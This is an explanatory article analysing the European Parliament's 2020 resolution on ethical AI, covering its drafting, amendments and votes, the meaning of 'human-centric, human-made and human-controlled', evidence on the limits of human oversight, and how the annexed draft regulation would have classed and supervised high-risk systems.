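# The European Parliament's 2020 principle of human-centric, human-made and human-controlled AI

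## What Parliament asked for in 2020 and how the text was drafted

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union (EU), adopted a resolution on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and related technologies. Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law and attached a complete draft. The official summary of the vote, the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), lists nine principles for the law, starting with "human-centric, human-made and human-controlled" AI.

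The resolution is not legally binding. In nearly every field, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, then amend the proposal and decide whether to pass it. The Council of the European Union's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament at its plenary part-session* (2020) lists nineteen texts that Parliament adopted that week. Only one is a legislative act, on unsold stocks of motorcycles and similar light vehicles, and the AI resolution is among the other eighteen. The regulation that Parliament requested, drafted in the resolution's annex, therefore never had legal force.

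Members relied on Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament ask the Commission for a proposal when it thinks the treaties call for a new law. An ordinary resolution needs a majority of those voting, but such a request needs a majority of all members, which was 353 votes in the 705-seat chamber of 2020. The Commission may decline, but it must give reasons. Under a 2010 agreement between the two institutions, it must also tell Parliament its plans within three months, and then either make a proposal within a year or include one in its next annual work programme.

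Ursula von der Leyen went further in July 2019, while seeking Parliament's vote to become Commission president. She promised to answer such requests with a legislative act, provided it respected proportionality, good law-making standards and subsidiarity (the rule that the EU acts only where member states cannot achieve the goal well enough alone). This political promise did not commit her to Parliament's wording or anything close to it.

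In February 2017, Parliament had used the same power to ask for civil-law rules on robotics, mostly about liability for damage caused by robots, and had asked the Commission to consider a European agency for the field. The Commission started with voluntary guidelines for companies. Its High-Level Expert Group on AI published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, setting out seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight. Von der Leyen had also promised AI legislation within her first hundred days in office, but on 19 February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, a consultation document that suggested binding duties for high-risk AI and a voluntary label for the rest. Parliament began drafting its text while that consultation was still open.

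### The case for binding law, and the case against too much of it

Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, had the job of arguing for something stronger than guidelines. He was the file's rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and steers it to a vote. He wrote an explanatory statement for the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the version the Legal Affairs Committee sent to the full chamber. The statement opens with a scene from the 1982 film *Blade Runner*. Rachael, who works for a company that makes humanoid robots called replicants, tells the bounty hunter Deckard that he seems to think its work does the public no good. Deckard answers that replicants are like any other machine, "either a benefit or a hazard", and that if they are a benefit they are not his problem.

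García del Blanco told those who wanted the sector to regulate itself that a public authority, unlike Deckard, has to care about the benefits as much as the hazards. It also has to care about aims such as less discrimination and a fairer, more sustainable society, which firms pursuing profit have no particular reason to serve. He also argued on commercial grounds that strict rules would make European AI more trusted abroad, and that they would apply to anyone who wanted to operate in the EU, wherever the technology came from.

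The argument relies more on the recitals, the lettered reasons at the head of the resolution, than on the film. The committee's version starts from the premise that people build and deploy AI, and that their choices determine its potential to benefit society (recital A). Existing EU law on consumers, employment, data protection, product safety and discrimination may not deal adequately with the risks (K). Ethical guidance such as the expert group's is "a good starting point", but it cannot ensure that developers, deployers and users act fairly, or guarantee people effective protection (Z). Common principles are therefore "only efficient where they are also enshrined in law", and where someone is identified as responsible for ensuring, assessing and monitoring compliance (Y). The law should be European because differing national rules would fragment the single market (I and X).

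The step from recital Z to recital Y is strong because a voluntary code offers no remedy against a developer who ignores it, and recital Y calls for enforcers as well as legal wording. Recital K is weaker because it reports "concerns" about existing law without identifying any harm that existing law failed to address.

That caution looks like a product of the negotiations. Alexandra Geese, a German Green who was rapporteur for the internal market committee's opinion, had tabled blunter wording. Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's files, lists her proposals in *195 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2020/2012(INL)*. One expresses "serious concerns" that the law "is not fit for purpose". Recital K still expresses concerns, but it drops the word "serious" and changes "is not" to "may no longer be". Another of her amendments, on the limits of the expert group's guidelines, is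 close to what became recital Z.

Mick Wallace, an Irish member of the Left group (GUE/NGL), proposed wording to the effect that truly ethical AI will inevitably conflict with the profit motive, and that an ethical framework cannot replace wide-ranging, binding regulation. Parltrack's *19 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2012(INL)* includes this wording. García del Blanco was already asking for binding rules, so the objection applies more to the 2019 guidelines than to his draft.

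Members who worried about over-regulation also got several limits into the text. According to recital L, the new framework "should refrain from over-regulation, by only closing existing legal loopholes". Under recital M, further legislative steps require a prior impact assessment, and the approach should be strictly proportionate so that small firms and start-ups can develop. In paragraph 146, which contains the request itself, the committee confined the proposal to "identified loopholes".

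Some of this follows amendments by Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)* contains two new recitals he proposed. One states that the EU already "has a strict legal framework in place", and the other that its rules on product safety and liability will continue to apply to AI, with certain adjustments. They became recital J almost word for word. Recital K, which follows, contains Geese's doubts about much the same body of law.

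The two can be reconciled, since strict law can still have loopholes. But together they leave unclear how large the loopholes are and how much new law Parliament was asking for. The annexed regulation has 24 articles, some of which apply to all AI in the EU regardless of risk, so it is hard to describe it as only closing loopholes.

In September 2020, Parliament's research service published *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, in which Evas (2020) argued that common EU legislation could boost the internal market and make the EU a global standard-setter in AI ethics. The abstract, catalogued as *Framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), gives the possible gain by 2030 as 3.3 to 4.6 million jobs and €221 to €299 billion.

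If the money figure means annual output, it is roughly 2% of the EU's 2019 economy. That is about €65,000 per projected job, close to what the average EU worker produced at the time. On that reading, the projected gain comes almost entirely from more people working rather than from higher output per worker.

The estimate is uncertain. It comes from a European added value assessment, which compares a scenario with common EU action to one without it. Nobody can observe the scenario without EU action, and the result depends on assumptions about trust, adoption and the cost of compliance. The study came out on 28 September, three days before the committee voted, so its figures concern an ethical framework in general, not the compromise that members were still finishing. It is also not the impact assessment called for in recital M, which would have to test a specific proposal and its effects on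 everyone concerned.

### Seven opinions and 1,489 amendments

García del Blanco's draft of spring 2020 already contained the text of a regulation. eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees* highlights two further proposals in the draft, a European certificate of ethical compliance and a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence. The draft was shorter than the committee's later report, where the paragraph on financial implications moved from number 32 to number 149.

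Much of the growth came from the seven other committees that wrote opinions: foreign affairs, internal market, transport, civil liberties, employment, environment and culture. For instance, the Legal Affairs Committee took long passages on autonomous weapons and defence, with few changes, from the June 2020 foreign affairs opinion by the Estonian liberal Urmas Paet.

Members tabled 1,489 amendments across the committees, according to Parltrack. Geese signed 195, Voss 152, and Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish liberal in the Renew Europe group, 134. These tallies can overlap because members often sign amendments jointly, but they give some idea of who was rewriting the text. In his amendments, Voss also changed the control principle itself, replacing "at any time" with "when needed". The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs says high-risk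 technologies based on artificial* that the negotiators had produced 75 pages of compromises by late September.

### The dispute over a European agency

The sharpest institutional disagreement was over who would run the system centrally. Under the spring draft, each member state would have its own supervisory authority, with the new agency above them. The agency would have had a good deal of influence over what the law meant in practice. It would have supervised the regulation's application, issued guidance, coordinated the national authorities, developed the certificate and held regular exchanges with industry and civil society. It would also have set the criteria for checking high-risk AI, while national bodies carried out the checks.

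When the Legal Affairs Committee first discussed the idea on 12 May 2020, a large majority of the political groups questioned it, according to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament*. These were the EPP, Renew Europe, the nationalist Identity and Democracy (ID) and the conservative ECR. García del Blanco offered to revise his text, but not because of cost alone. He told colleagues that the only acceptable reason for dropping the agency would be that it had "no added value".

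Voss's amendments, as Parltrack records them, delete the recital calling for the agency, the subheading, the paragraphs recalling Parliament's 2017 request, and the agency's list of tasks. Instead, they would have national authorities cooperate with one another, with the Commission and with "other relevant institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union".

The compromise took over much of that phrase but kept a central coordinator. Throughout, the European Parliament's report assigns coordination to the Commission "and/or" any relevant EU bodies "that may be designated", and recital AB leaves it to the Commission to find an appropriate structure. Paragraph 128 suggests three existing bodies as candidates: the cybersecurity agency ENISA, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Ombudsman.

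None of this rules out an agency, and the side of the rapporteur, García del Blanco, wanted one. His explanatory statement still includes a sentence on how "establishing a European agency" will harmonise national practice. Parliament does not vote on explanatory statements, so the sentence is evidence of what he wanted, not of what Parliament requested.

His group repeated the wish in the plenary debate of 19 October. Marcos Ros Sempere, who spoke in his absence, described long and complex negotiations between groups that had started from very different positions. He said that the Commission should now evaluate which existing or future bodies could do the work, and that the Socialists still saw added value in a dedicated agency (transcript, European Parliament, *Digiteenuste õigusakt ja siseturu toimimise täiustamine*, 2020). In effect, members had left the question to the Commission. Stahl,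 Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) later drew up terms of reference for a European Agency for AI and compared it with the board that the Commission had by then put in its draft AI Act.

### The votes and the Commission's answer

The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report on 1 October by 20 votes to none, with 4 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*. In the roll call, every EPP, Socialist, Renew, Green and ECR member voted in favour, as did one unattached member. The abstentions came from three ID members (Gunnar Beck, Jean-Paul Garraud and Gilles Lebreton) and Manon Aubry of the Left.

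A roll call does not record why members voted as they did, and the surrounding record supports only guesses. Wallace's amendment suggests that some members on the left found the approach too soft. ID had questioned the agency in May, but the committee had dropped it by October, so the agency cannot be the whole explanation.

Parltrack lists eleven plenary votes on the file, six of them on amendments. Members also voted in two parts on the definition of "injury or harm" and on the article about social responsibility and gender equality. Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* reported that The Left tried and failed to add a moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces that would last until the risks were gone.

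The resolution then passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The votes in favour exceeded the Article 225 threshold by more than 200. The 132 members who opposed the resolution or abstained outnumbered ID and the Left combined, so at least some of them sat in other groups.

Parliament adopted two related resolutions the same day. One, by Voss, asked for a civil liability regime with compulsory insurance for high-risk AI. The other, by the French liberal Stéphane Séjourné, dealt with intellectual property. It rejected legal personality for AI and distinguished works that people make with AI's help from works that AI generates alone.

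The Commission owed Parliament a formal reply, but Parltrack's list of documents for the file, which runs from the draft report to Parliament's decision, includes none. The Commission answered in substance by proposing the AI Act in April 2021, six months after the vote and well within the one-year limit.

That timing is weak evidence of Parliament's influence, because the Commission was already planning to legislate. Its February White Paper had pointed towards legislation, and its work programme called for AI legislation covering safety, liability and fundamental rights. On 14 October, six days before the vote, Justice Commissioner Didier Reynders confirmed at an online seminar that the Commission intended to act as early as the following year, Agence Europe reported. It was still unclear how much of Parliament's draft the Commission would use.

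## What "human-centric", "human-made" and "human-controlled" mean

Part A of the annex, which sets out the aims of the requested regulation, lists "human-centric, human-made and human-controlled" AI as a principle but does not define the phrase. Part B, the regulation itself, defines fifteen terms in Article 4, but none of these three.

Article 7 comes closest to explaining the terms, but it covers only high-risk AI (roughly, AI with a significant risk of causing harm in breach of fundamental rights or safety rules). In the committee's version, which the European Parliament published on 8 October, the article is headed "Human-centric and human-made artificial intelligence", but its two paragraphs deal with human control and don't address either term in the heading. Paragraph 1 requires people to develop, deploy and use the technology in a way that "guarantees full human oversight at any time".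 Paragraph 2 requires that they be able to regain full human control "when needed", including by altering or halting the technology.

The mismatch probably dates from the negotiations. Parltrack records an amendment by Voss to the spring draft's list of principles, where the entry reads "human-centric and human-made". "Human-controlled" was added to the list before the committee voted, but the headings did not change. Readers could easily miss the addition, and a day after the plenary vote, SCL's *Proposed EU rules for AI seek to boost innovation* (2020), a news report from a British society for technology lawyers, mentioned only the first two terms.

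The meaning therefore has to come from the resolution's recitals and paragraphs, and from the numbered recitals of the requested regulation (the "draft recitals"). In EU law, recitals can guide a court's reading of an article but cannot create a duty on their own. The plenary did not change the resolution's main passages. The Romanian edition of the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Cadrul de aspecte etice asociate cu inteligența artificială, robotica și tehnologiile conexe* (2020), matches the committee's English text in recital A and paragraphs 2, 10 and 11.

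### Human-centric

In paragraph 2, members wanted the law to guarantee that AI exists "to serve people and not replace or decide for them", with the ultimate goal of greater well-being for everyone. Under paragraph 10, AI should always serve human beings "and never the other way round". Under draft recital 9, AI should "complement human capabilities, not substitute them", and should not go against citizens' best interests.

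"Human-centric" is the only one of the three terms that clearly applies to all AI. Draft recital 12 confines most duties to high-risk systems, but it keeps a "general obligation" to develop, deploy and use any AI "in a human-centric manner", which would cover spam filters as well as surgical robots. The matching Article 5(1) requires all AI to respect human dignity, autonomy, safety and the other rights in the Charter, but it does not use the word "human-centric" or mention replacement.

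Article 6(1) of the spring draft, as it appears in Parltrack's record of another Voss amendment, contained an explicit duty to act in a human-centric manner, with the aim of contributing to a "democratic, pluralistic and equitable society". A separate amendment in Parltrack's full list would have added regard for the "centrality and irreplaceability of human beings" to draft Article 5. Neither passage is in the articles that the committee adopted. The idea that AI should serve people and not replace them remained only in paragraphs and recitals, and a supervisory authority could not have enforced those alone.

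That matters most when a system is better at the job than the person it replaces. According to recital Q, human error plays a part in about 95% of road accidents in the EU, and AI has "great" potential to reduce it. A self-driving car that crashes less often than a human driver serves the well-being that paragraph 2 names as the ultimate aim, but it also replaces the driver and makes the driver's decisions, which the same paragraph warns against. Members clearly did not want to ban such cars, since they praised them in paragraph 48 for helping people with reduced mobility. They also accepted in recital C that AI could replace workers who do repetitive tasks, and in paragraph 46 they asked member states to consider whether shorter working hours should follow.

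A narrower reading fits these passages better, namely that AI may take over tasks but not authority over other people. Paragraph 71 states that "AI should never replace humans in issuing judgments". Paragraph 70 opposes using AI to take public-sector decisions autonomously where they directly and significantly affect citizens' rights. Neither paragraph makes an exception for a system that is more accurate than the judge or official. That is defensible if the concern is that a defendant should face someone who can listen and answer for the verdict. But if the system would convict fewer innocent people, keeping human judges means more wrongful convictions, and the resolution does not address that harm. The narrower reading is also hard to reconcile with draft recital 9, where "not substitute" covers human capabilities in general and would exclude even a pocket calculator, since it substitutes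 for mental arithmetic.

Critics can fairly call the term vague, because almost any seller can describe a product as human-centric and people's interests conflict. A hiring system that rejects applicants in seconds serves the employer, but it is much less clear that it serves the applicants. In paragraph 3, members noted the "asymmetry" between those who use AI and those who are subject to it, but they did not say whose interests come first. The best reply is that the Charter supplies the content, though the word "human-centric" then adds very little. The Charter lists rights that courts already interpret, so a hiring system that discriminates would breach Article 5(1) whatever its maker calls it. Article 5(1) would also have added to the law, because the Charter is addressed to EU institutions and member states, while the article would have covered private companies as well.

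Another objection is that a principle centred on humans neglects animals and nature. The draft addresses nature well, since environmental sustainability is a separate principle in the same list and Article 11 requires authorities to assess high-risk AI for its energy consumption, waste and carbon footprint, among other things. It does less for animals. Articles 7 to 12, which contain the main duties, do not mention them, and the definition of high risk depends on harm to "individuals or society". A system that manages crowding in poultry sheds could cause a great deal of suffering without being classed as high-risk because of that suffering.

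Paragraph 10 offers the term some defence, because it contrasts people with technology, not with other animals, and so does not rank human interests above animal ones. The EU treaties also recognise animals as sentient beings and require lawmakers to have full regard to their welfare in internal market policy, the field in which Parliament placed the requested regulation. However, that duty falls on lawmakers, not on whoever builds the poultry system. The objection seems right about animals, and the remedy would have been an express duty in the articles rather than a different adjective in the list.

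### Human-made

"Human-made" could mean that people must answer for what AI does because they build it. It could also mean that only people may build AI. The text supports the first reading much better.

Recital A's premise that people build and deploy AI fits that reading. Draft recital 28 makes developers, deployers and users responsible for harm "to the extent of their involvement", and draft recital 29 adds that developers and deployers should generally be considered responsible for preventing it. Voss proposed deleting the spring draft's version of recital 29, but the recital stayed in the text.

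Article 4 likewise defines a developer as any human being or legal entity, such as a company, whose decisions "determine and control the course or manner" of development. The developer is whoever makes those decisions, regardless of who writes the code. An AI system is neither a human being nor a legal entity, so it could not be the developer, and a company could not transfer its responsibility to one.

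By contrast, no article bans AI built by machines. Paragraph 11 even seems to imply that machines will do some of the building. It says that the development, deployment and use of high-risk AI, "including but not exclusively by human beings", should always be ethically guided. This is not conclusive, because members may have been thinking only of use, for instance when one program calls on another. But the phrase was already in the spring draft, in the first paragraph under the heading "Human-centric and human-made artificial intelligence". García del Blanco is unlikely to have meant the heading as a ban and then contradicted it in the first sentence below it. The Romanian translation, "creată de om" ("created by man"), can be read in the same two ways.

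Voss apparently wanted to delete "and human-made" from the heading of the draft article, the resolution's subheading and the list of principles. Parltrack prints deleted and inserted words together without marking either, and his amendment to the article's heading looks identical to the original heading. The amendment therefore adds no words, so it must remove some. Another copy of Parltrack's record leaves out text from the point where a deletion starts, and there the heading ends after "Human-centric". His amendments to the subheading and the list also add no words, so they probably remove the same phrase. Parltrack's entries include no reason for the change, and the committee kept "human-made".

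Whether "human-made" is a restriction or a statement about responsibility now matters in practice, because AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. If it were a restriction, those laboratories could hardly offer their newest models in the EU. If it is about responsibility, little changes. The company decides what to build, what data to use and when to release the model, so it is still the developer, as it would be if it had bought the code from a contractor.

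Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI system also chooses the design, selects the training data and starts the training run, so that the company decides only the goal and the budget. Since draft recital 28 ties responsibility to the "extent" of involvement, the company could argue that it was barely involved. The better answer is that delegating is itself a decision that determines "the course or manner" of development, and that a company able to stop the work still controls it. A court could reach this conclusion from the definition in Article 4, although the drafters did not state it explicitly and had little reason to in 2020.

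### Human-controlled

Article 7 requires that people can oversee an AI system "at any time" and regain control of it "when needed". Oversight means that people can follow, review and judge what the system does, while regaining control means that they can change its behaviour or stop it. If a hospital used AI to rank emergency patients, for example, a nurse with oversight could see and question the ranking at any point in the shift, and could regain control by overruling the ranking or switching the system off.

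Draft recital 10 explains what control includes. Decisions "made or informed by" AI should remain subject to "meaningful human review, judgment, intervention and control". However complex the technology is, its deployer or user should at least be able to trigger a fail-safe shutdown, alter or halt its operation, or return it to an earlier safe state. As far as Parltrack's record of Voss's amendment shows, the spring draft mentioned only altering and halting, and the shutdown and the return to a safe state were added later.

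The committee expanded the list of controls but narrowed the principle in other ways. The civil-liberties group Statewatch reproduced part of the spring draft on its page *European Parliament*. The draft's first paragraph covered all AI and called for "the retrieval of human control at any time". Voss's amendment changed "at any time" to "when needed" and limited the paragraph to high-risk AI. The paragraph became paragraph 11, with both changes. Other members may have asked for the same changes, so this does not prove that his amendment caused them.

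Paragraph 11 also calls for "democratic oversight", where the draft had referred to human agency and oversight. The new wording suggests supervision by public institutions as well as by the system's operator. Article 7 of the draft law kept "human oversight", so the resolution and the draft law use "oversight" in somewhat different senses.

The change from "at any time" to "when needed" probably did little to weaken the principle for the engineers who build a system. Nobody knows in advance when the need will arise, so people must still be able to stop the system at almost any moment. The change matters more for the operator, who could take over without giving a reason under "at any time", but now needs somebody to judge that the need exists, which a manager or supplier could dispute. The draft article had tied the duty to a risk of breaching the regulation's ethical principles, but the committee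 removed that condition. The best guide is now draft recital 10, under which control is needed when compliance with EU law or with the regulation is at risk.

Neither wording covers actions that nobody can undo. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and cost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Staff eventually halted the program, but that did not cancel the trades. Similarly, if an AI agent publishes a private medical file, returning the agent to a "previous state" does not make the file private again.

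Both cases would satisfy Article 7(2) as long as someone could have stopped the system. Article 8 helps a little by requiring a fall-back plan for safety and security risks, as does Article 13 by giving victims a right to seek redress afterwards. An irreversible action, however, calls for a person's approval beforehand. One could read that requirement into "full human oversight at any time", but Article 7 does not state it, and a company could reasonably argue that watching a system is not the same as approving each step.

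### Does human oversight work?

Approval beforehand would help only if the person notices that something is wrong, and people often do not. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

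Trained specialists reviewed every case, which is about as much oversight as Article 7(1) could require. The experiment shows that reviewers are least reliable when the AI is wrong, which is when their review matters. It does not show that doctors do worse with AI overall, since that depends on how often the AI is wrong. Experience helped, so training has some value, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases in which the AI was wrong.

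A similar view appeared in legal scholarship soon after Parliament's vote. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, first circulated in 2021, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because having a human reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to that reviewer. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before they use it.

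His review is several years old and covers only government, but the EU's data protection supervisor has since given a similar warning. The EDPS (2025) described a "significant risk" that both the organisations using automated decision-making and the people affected by it will assume that human operators inevitably catch any anomaly. That assumption encourages them to rely on the system too much. Article 7 does not mention this danger. The AI Act's later article on oversight does mention over-reliance, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

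The word "guarantees" in Article 7(1) is the hardest part to reconcile with the evidence. A developer can guarantee that a person has the information, time and authority to intervene, but not that the person will spot the error. If the article requires only the opportunity to intervene, developers can comply, but it offers less protection than it seems to. If it requires oversight to be effective, few high-risk systems could comply.

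An inspector would face the same difficulty. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts oversight with matters such as documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy, for which regulators can set standards and thresholds. Effective human oversight is harder to assess this way. An authority can quickly check that a stop button exists and that someone is assigned to it. To learn whether that person would press it in time, the authority would have to run something like the mammogram experiment, with deliberate errors, on the people who do the job.

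## How the proposed regulation would have worked

The oversight rules in Article 7 would have applied to only some of the systems the requested regulation covered. Under Article 3, the regulation would have applied if anyone developed, deployed or used any part of a technology in the EU, even if the software and data were on servers elsewhere. Article 4 defines AI as a system that displays intelligent behaviour, for instance by interpreting its environment and acting "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve specific goals. Parliament's draft also covered robotics and "related technologies", which include anything capable of detecting "biometric, genetic or other data" and so, read literally, even barcode scanners.

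The draft makes no exception for research, private use or the armed forces. Lazcoz Moratinos (2020), in *Análisis de la propuesta de reglamento sobre los principios éticos*, an article in a University of Seville law journal, noted that the draft's high-risk list includes autonomous military systems, although the Commission's White Paper had expressly excluded military uses. Regulating them also fits poorly with the draft's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is for harmonising the internal market. The treaties leave national security to the member states.

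Such a wide scope was tolerable because only high-risk technology would have faced the detailed duties in Articles 6 to 12. Other technology would mainly have had to respect EU law and the Charter under Article 5. But Article 17 would have required all AI, even a small firm's harmless product, to follow governance standards set by national authorities. Developers and deployers would also have had to check the quality of external data sources "where feasible".

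### Which systems counted as high-risk

Under Article 14, a technology would have been high-risk if it created a significant risk of injury or harm to individuals or society, in breach of the fundamental rights and safety rules in EU law. The supervisory authority would have weighed the specific use, the sector and the severity of the possible harm. "Injury or harm" included mental injury, financial loss, the loss of a job or an educational opportunity, loss of privacy, and any breach of EU law detrimental to a person.

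The annex then greatly narrows the test. It lists eight sectors: employment, education, healthcare, transport, energy, defence and security, finance (including banking and insurance), and parts of the public sector. It also lists fourteen uses, such as recruitment, granting loans and automated driving. The heading describes the list as "exhaustive and cumulative" without defining "cumulative". Lazcoz Moratinos took it to mean that a technology must match both a sector and a use, as in the White Paper's test. Séjourné had proposed much the same in May 2020, in amendments recorded in Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane Séjourné related to 2020/2012(INL)*. The amendments made high-risk status depend on the sector and the manner of use, with an exhaustive list in an annex.

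On that reading, the lists sort some familiar systems as follows. Even where both lists match, the authority must still find a significant risk.

| System | Listed sector | Listed use | Could it be high-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scoring | Finance | Granting loans | Yes |
| CV screening | Employment | Recruitment | Yes |
| Choosing which staff to dismiss | Employment | None | No |
| Setting insurance premiums | Insurance | Possibly "etc." | Unclear |
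| Targeting voters with messages | None | Political campaigns | No |
| General-purpose chatbot | None | None | Only in a listed use |

Loan scoring would clearly have counted as high-risk because a wrongful refusal causes financial loss, a lender may score hundreds of thousands of people, and a biased score would breach the right to non-discrimination.

The list of uses omits dismissals, which is strange because the draft's definition of harm mentions loss of employment. The list is meant to be exhaustive, but one entry reads "Trading, brokering, taxation, etc.", so it is unclear whether insurance is covered.

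Members listed "electoral processes and political campaigns" as a high-risk use but included no matching sector, which looks like a mistake. The public-sector entry covers only asylum, migration, border controls, the judiciary and social security, so even an election office's software would not fit. A court might try to give the entry effect by treating a match on either the sector list or the use list as enough. But then a hospital's appointment calendar would pass the first stage of the test just because healthcare is a listed sector.

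A deeper problem is that the test depends on a system's "specific use or purpose", and a general-purpose chatbot has no single one. An employer's use of a chatbot to rank job applicants would match both lists. But if the same chatbot encouraged a suicidal user to self-harm, it would match neither list, even though it could cause the kind of injury that Article 4 describes. Any list of uses will miss some harms from systems that people use for almost everything, though the drafters deserve little blame for this because ChatGPT appeared two years after the vote.

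The Commission could have filled some of these gaps without a new law. Article 14 would have let it update the annex and draw up a common list of specific high-risk technologies through delegated acts (rules the Commission makes under powers a law gives it). Parliament or the Council could have blocked each act within three months. The power would have lasted only five years, and the draft contains no procedure for renewing it.

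Lazcoz Moratinos welcomed the lists for their legal certainty but found the severity criterion too vague. Draft recital 11 bases severity on the extent of the harm, the number of people affected, the total value of the damage and the harm to society as a whole. Since a recital only guides interpretation, he recommended moving these factors into Article 14. That would be an improvement, but authorities would still lack a rule for comparing a small loss for a million people with a serious injury to one.

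### What high-risk systems would have had to do

Article 8 contains most of the technical duties. A high-risk system must meet minimum cybersecurity standards, perform reliably and accurately, and, where errors are unavoidable, indicate how likely they are. It must be "easily explainable", so that others can review its technical processes, and it must let people know that they are dealing with AI. If it does not meet these requirements, someone must be able to switch off the affected functions and restore an earlier safe state.

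The "developer, deployer or user" must be able to demonstrate compliance with these requirements. That is reasonable for a bank or a software company, but the definition of a user includes private individuals, so a passenger in a self-driving taxi could in theory have to prove that the taxi met cybersecurity standards. Draft recital 17 avoids this result by making people responsible only "to the extent of their involvement".

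Article 9 requires software, algorithms and data to be unbiased and forbids discrimination on a long list of grounds, including sex, age, disability, education, economic status and criminal record. It allows different treatment only for a legitimate aim, and only if no less discriminatory alternative exists. Lenders and employers would often need this exception, because lenders look at income and employers look at education. Draft recital 25 mentions "objective requirements for holding a professional occupation" as a legitimate aim, which helps employers, but it does not mention an applicant's ability to repay a loan. Lenders would have to rely on the general wording of Article 9 and on EU consumer credit law, which already obliges them to check creditworthiness.

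Some of the duties in Article 10 are prohibitions that an authority could check, such as the bans on interfering in elections and on widening the gender gap by denying equal opportunities. But the article also requires every high-risk system to promote "quality education and digital literacy", which makes little sense for software that controls a power station. The election rule would not cover campaign tools, which are the most likely to break it, because they would not count as high-risk. After the environmental assessment under Article 11, authorities would also have to ensure that the system's environmental impact was reduced.

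Article 12 reserves remote biometric identification in public areas, such as facial recognition in a railway station, for public authorities. They could have used it only for reasons of substantial public interest, and would have had to disclose it and limit it to particular aims, places and periods. However, Article 6 applies the whole chapter only to high-risk technology, and the annex lists neither retail nor biometric identification. A shopping centre could therefore have argued that Article 12 did not cover its facial recognition system. A court might well have rejected the argument, because Article 12 itself states that the practice "carries specific risks for fundamental rights". Data protection law would still have applied in any case.

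The right to redress in Article 13 covers companies as well as people. The article does not specify which court or body they should go to, who has to prove what, or what they could obtain.

### Authorities, certificates and whistle-blowers

Each member state's supervisory authority, an independent public body, would decide which technologies were high-risk, assess whether they complied, monitor them afterwards and issue the certificates. It would also advise small firms, run a forum for researchers, industry and civil society, and be the first point of contact for anyone who suspected a breach.

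After the dispute over a European agency, the job of coordinating these authorities fell to the Commission "and/or" other EU bodies. The coordinator would write binding guidelines for the authorities on how to carry out the assessments, and non-binding guidelines for companies. Germany and Portugal would then test systems by the same method, but the draft has no rule on which authority should assess a system used in both countries.

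A high-risk system that passed its assessment would have received a European certificate of ethical compliance. Developers, deployers and users of other systems could have applied for one voluntarily. For them, it would mainly have been a selling point. The resolution tried to create demand by asking schools and universities to aim for certified systems (paragraph 119), and it suggested making the certificate a condition for selling high-risk AI to public bodies (paragraph 136). The articles of the proposed regulation include neither measure, and they do not provide for the certificate's expiry or withdrawal.

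Article 19 extends the EU's 2019 whistle-blower directive to breaches of the regulation. A recruiter who noticed that her employer's software kept rejecting older applicants could report it internally or to the authorities, and her employer could not lawfully dismiss or demote her for doing so. This may be one of the draft's most practical provisions, because outsiders rarely see enough of a system's decisions to notice a pattern.

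### A CV-screening tool from start to finish

Suppose a Dutch supermarket chain buys a CV-screening tool from a Canadian company. Equal numbers of men and women apply for jobs, and the tool passes the top quarter of applications to a recruiter. The regulation would apply wherever the servers are, because the chain uses the tool in the Netherlands.

First, the Dutch supervisory authority carries out a risk assessment. The use is clearly recruitment, and the sector should be employment. The chain could object that it is in retail, which is not on the list, but the objection would probably fail, because otherwise the rule would cover little more than recruitment agencies. The authority classes the tool as high-risk because it can deprive thousands of people of a job opportunity and because past hiring data may reflect past prejudice.

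The authority then carries out the compliance assessment, inspecting the documentation, the error rates and the arrangements for human oversight. It finds that the tool shortlists 30% of the men and 20% of the women, largely because it marks people down for gaps in employment. The chain argues that recent experience matters in its shops. But when the developer removes the penalty for gaps, the tool predicts performance at work almost as well, and the difference between men and women nearly disappears. Because this less discriminatory alternative exists, the original version fails under Article 9. The revised version passes and receives its certificate.

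The system works only if the authority knows about the tool, but the draft does not require the developer or the chain to notify anyone. Lazcoz Moratinos described the assessment as taking place in advance, in line with the resolution, yet no article forbids the chain from starting to use the tool before the authority has finished.

If a recruiter's software rejected a woman who had spent four years caring for her children, she might not know that software was involved. Article 8 requires disclosure to "users", and the user here is arguably the recruiter. Paragraph 110 of the resolution calls for employers to inform applicants in writing and explain how to ask for a human review, but no article of the proposed regulation requires this. Existing data protection law provides some of this protection, mainly where software makes the decision without meaningful human involvement.

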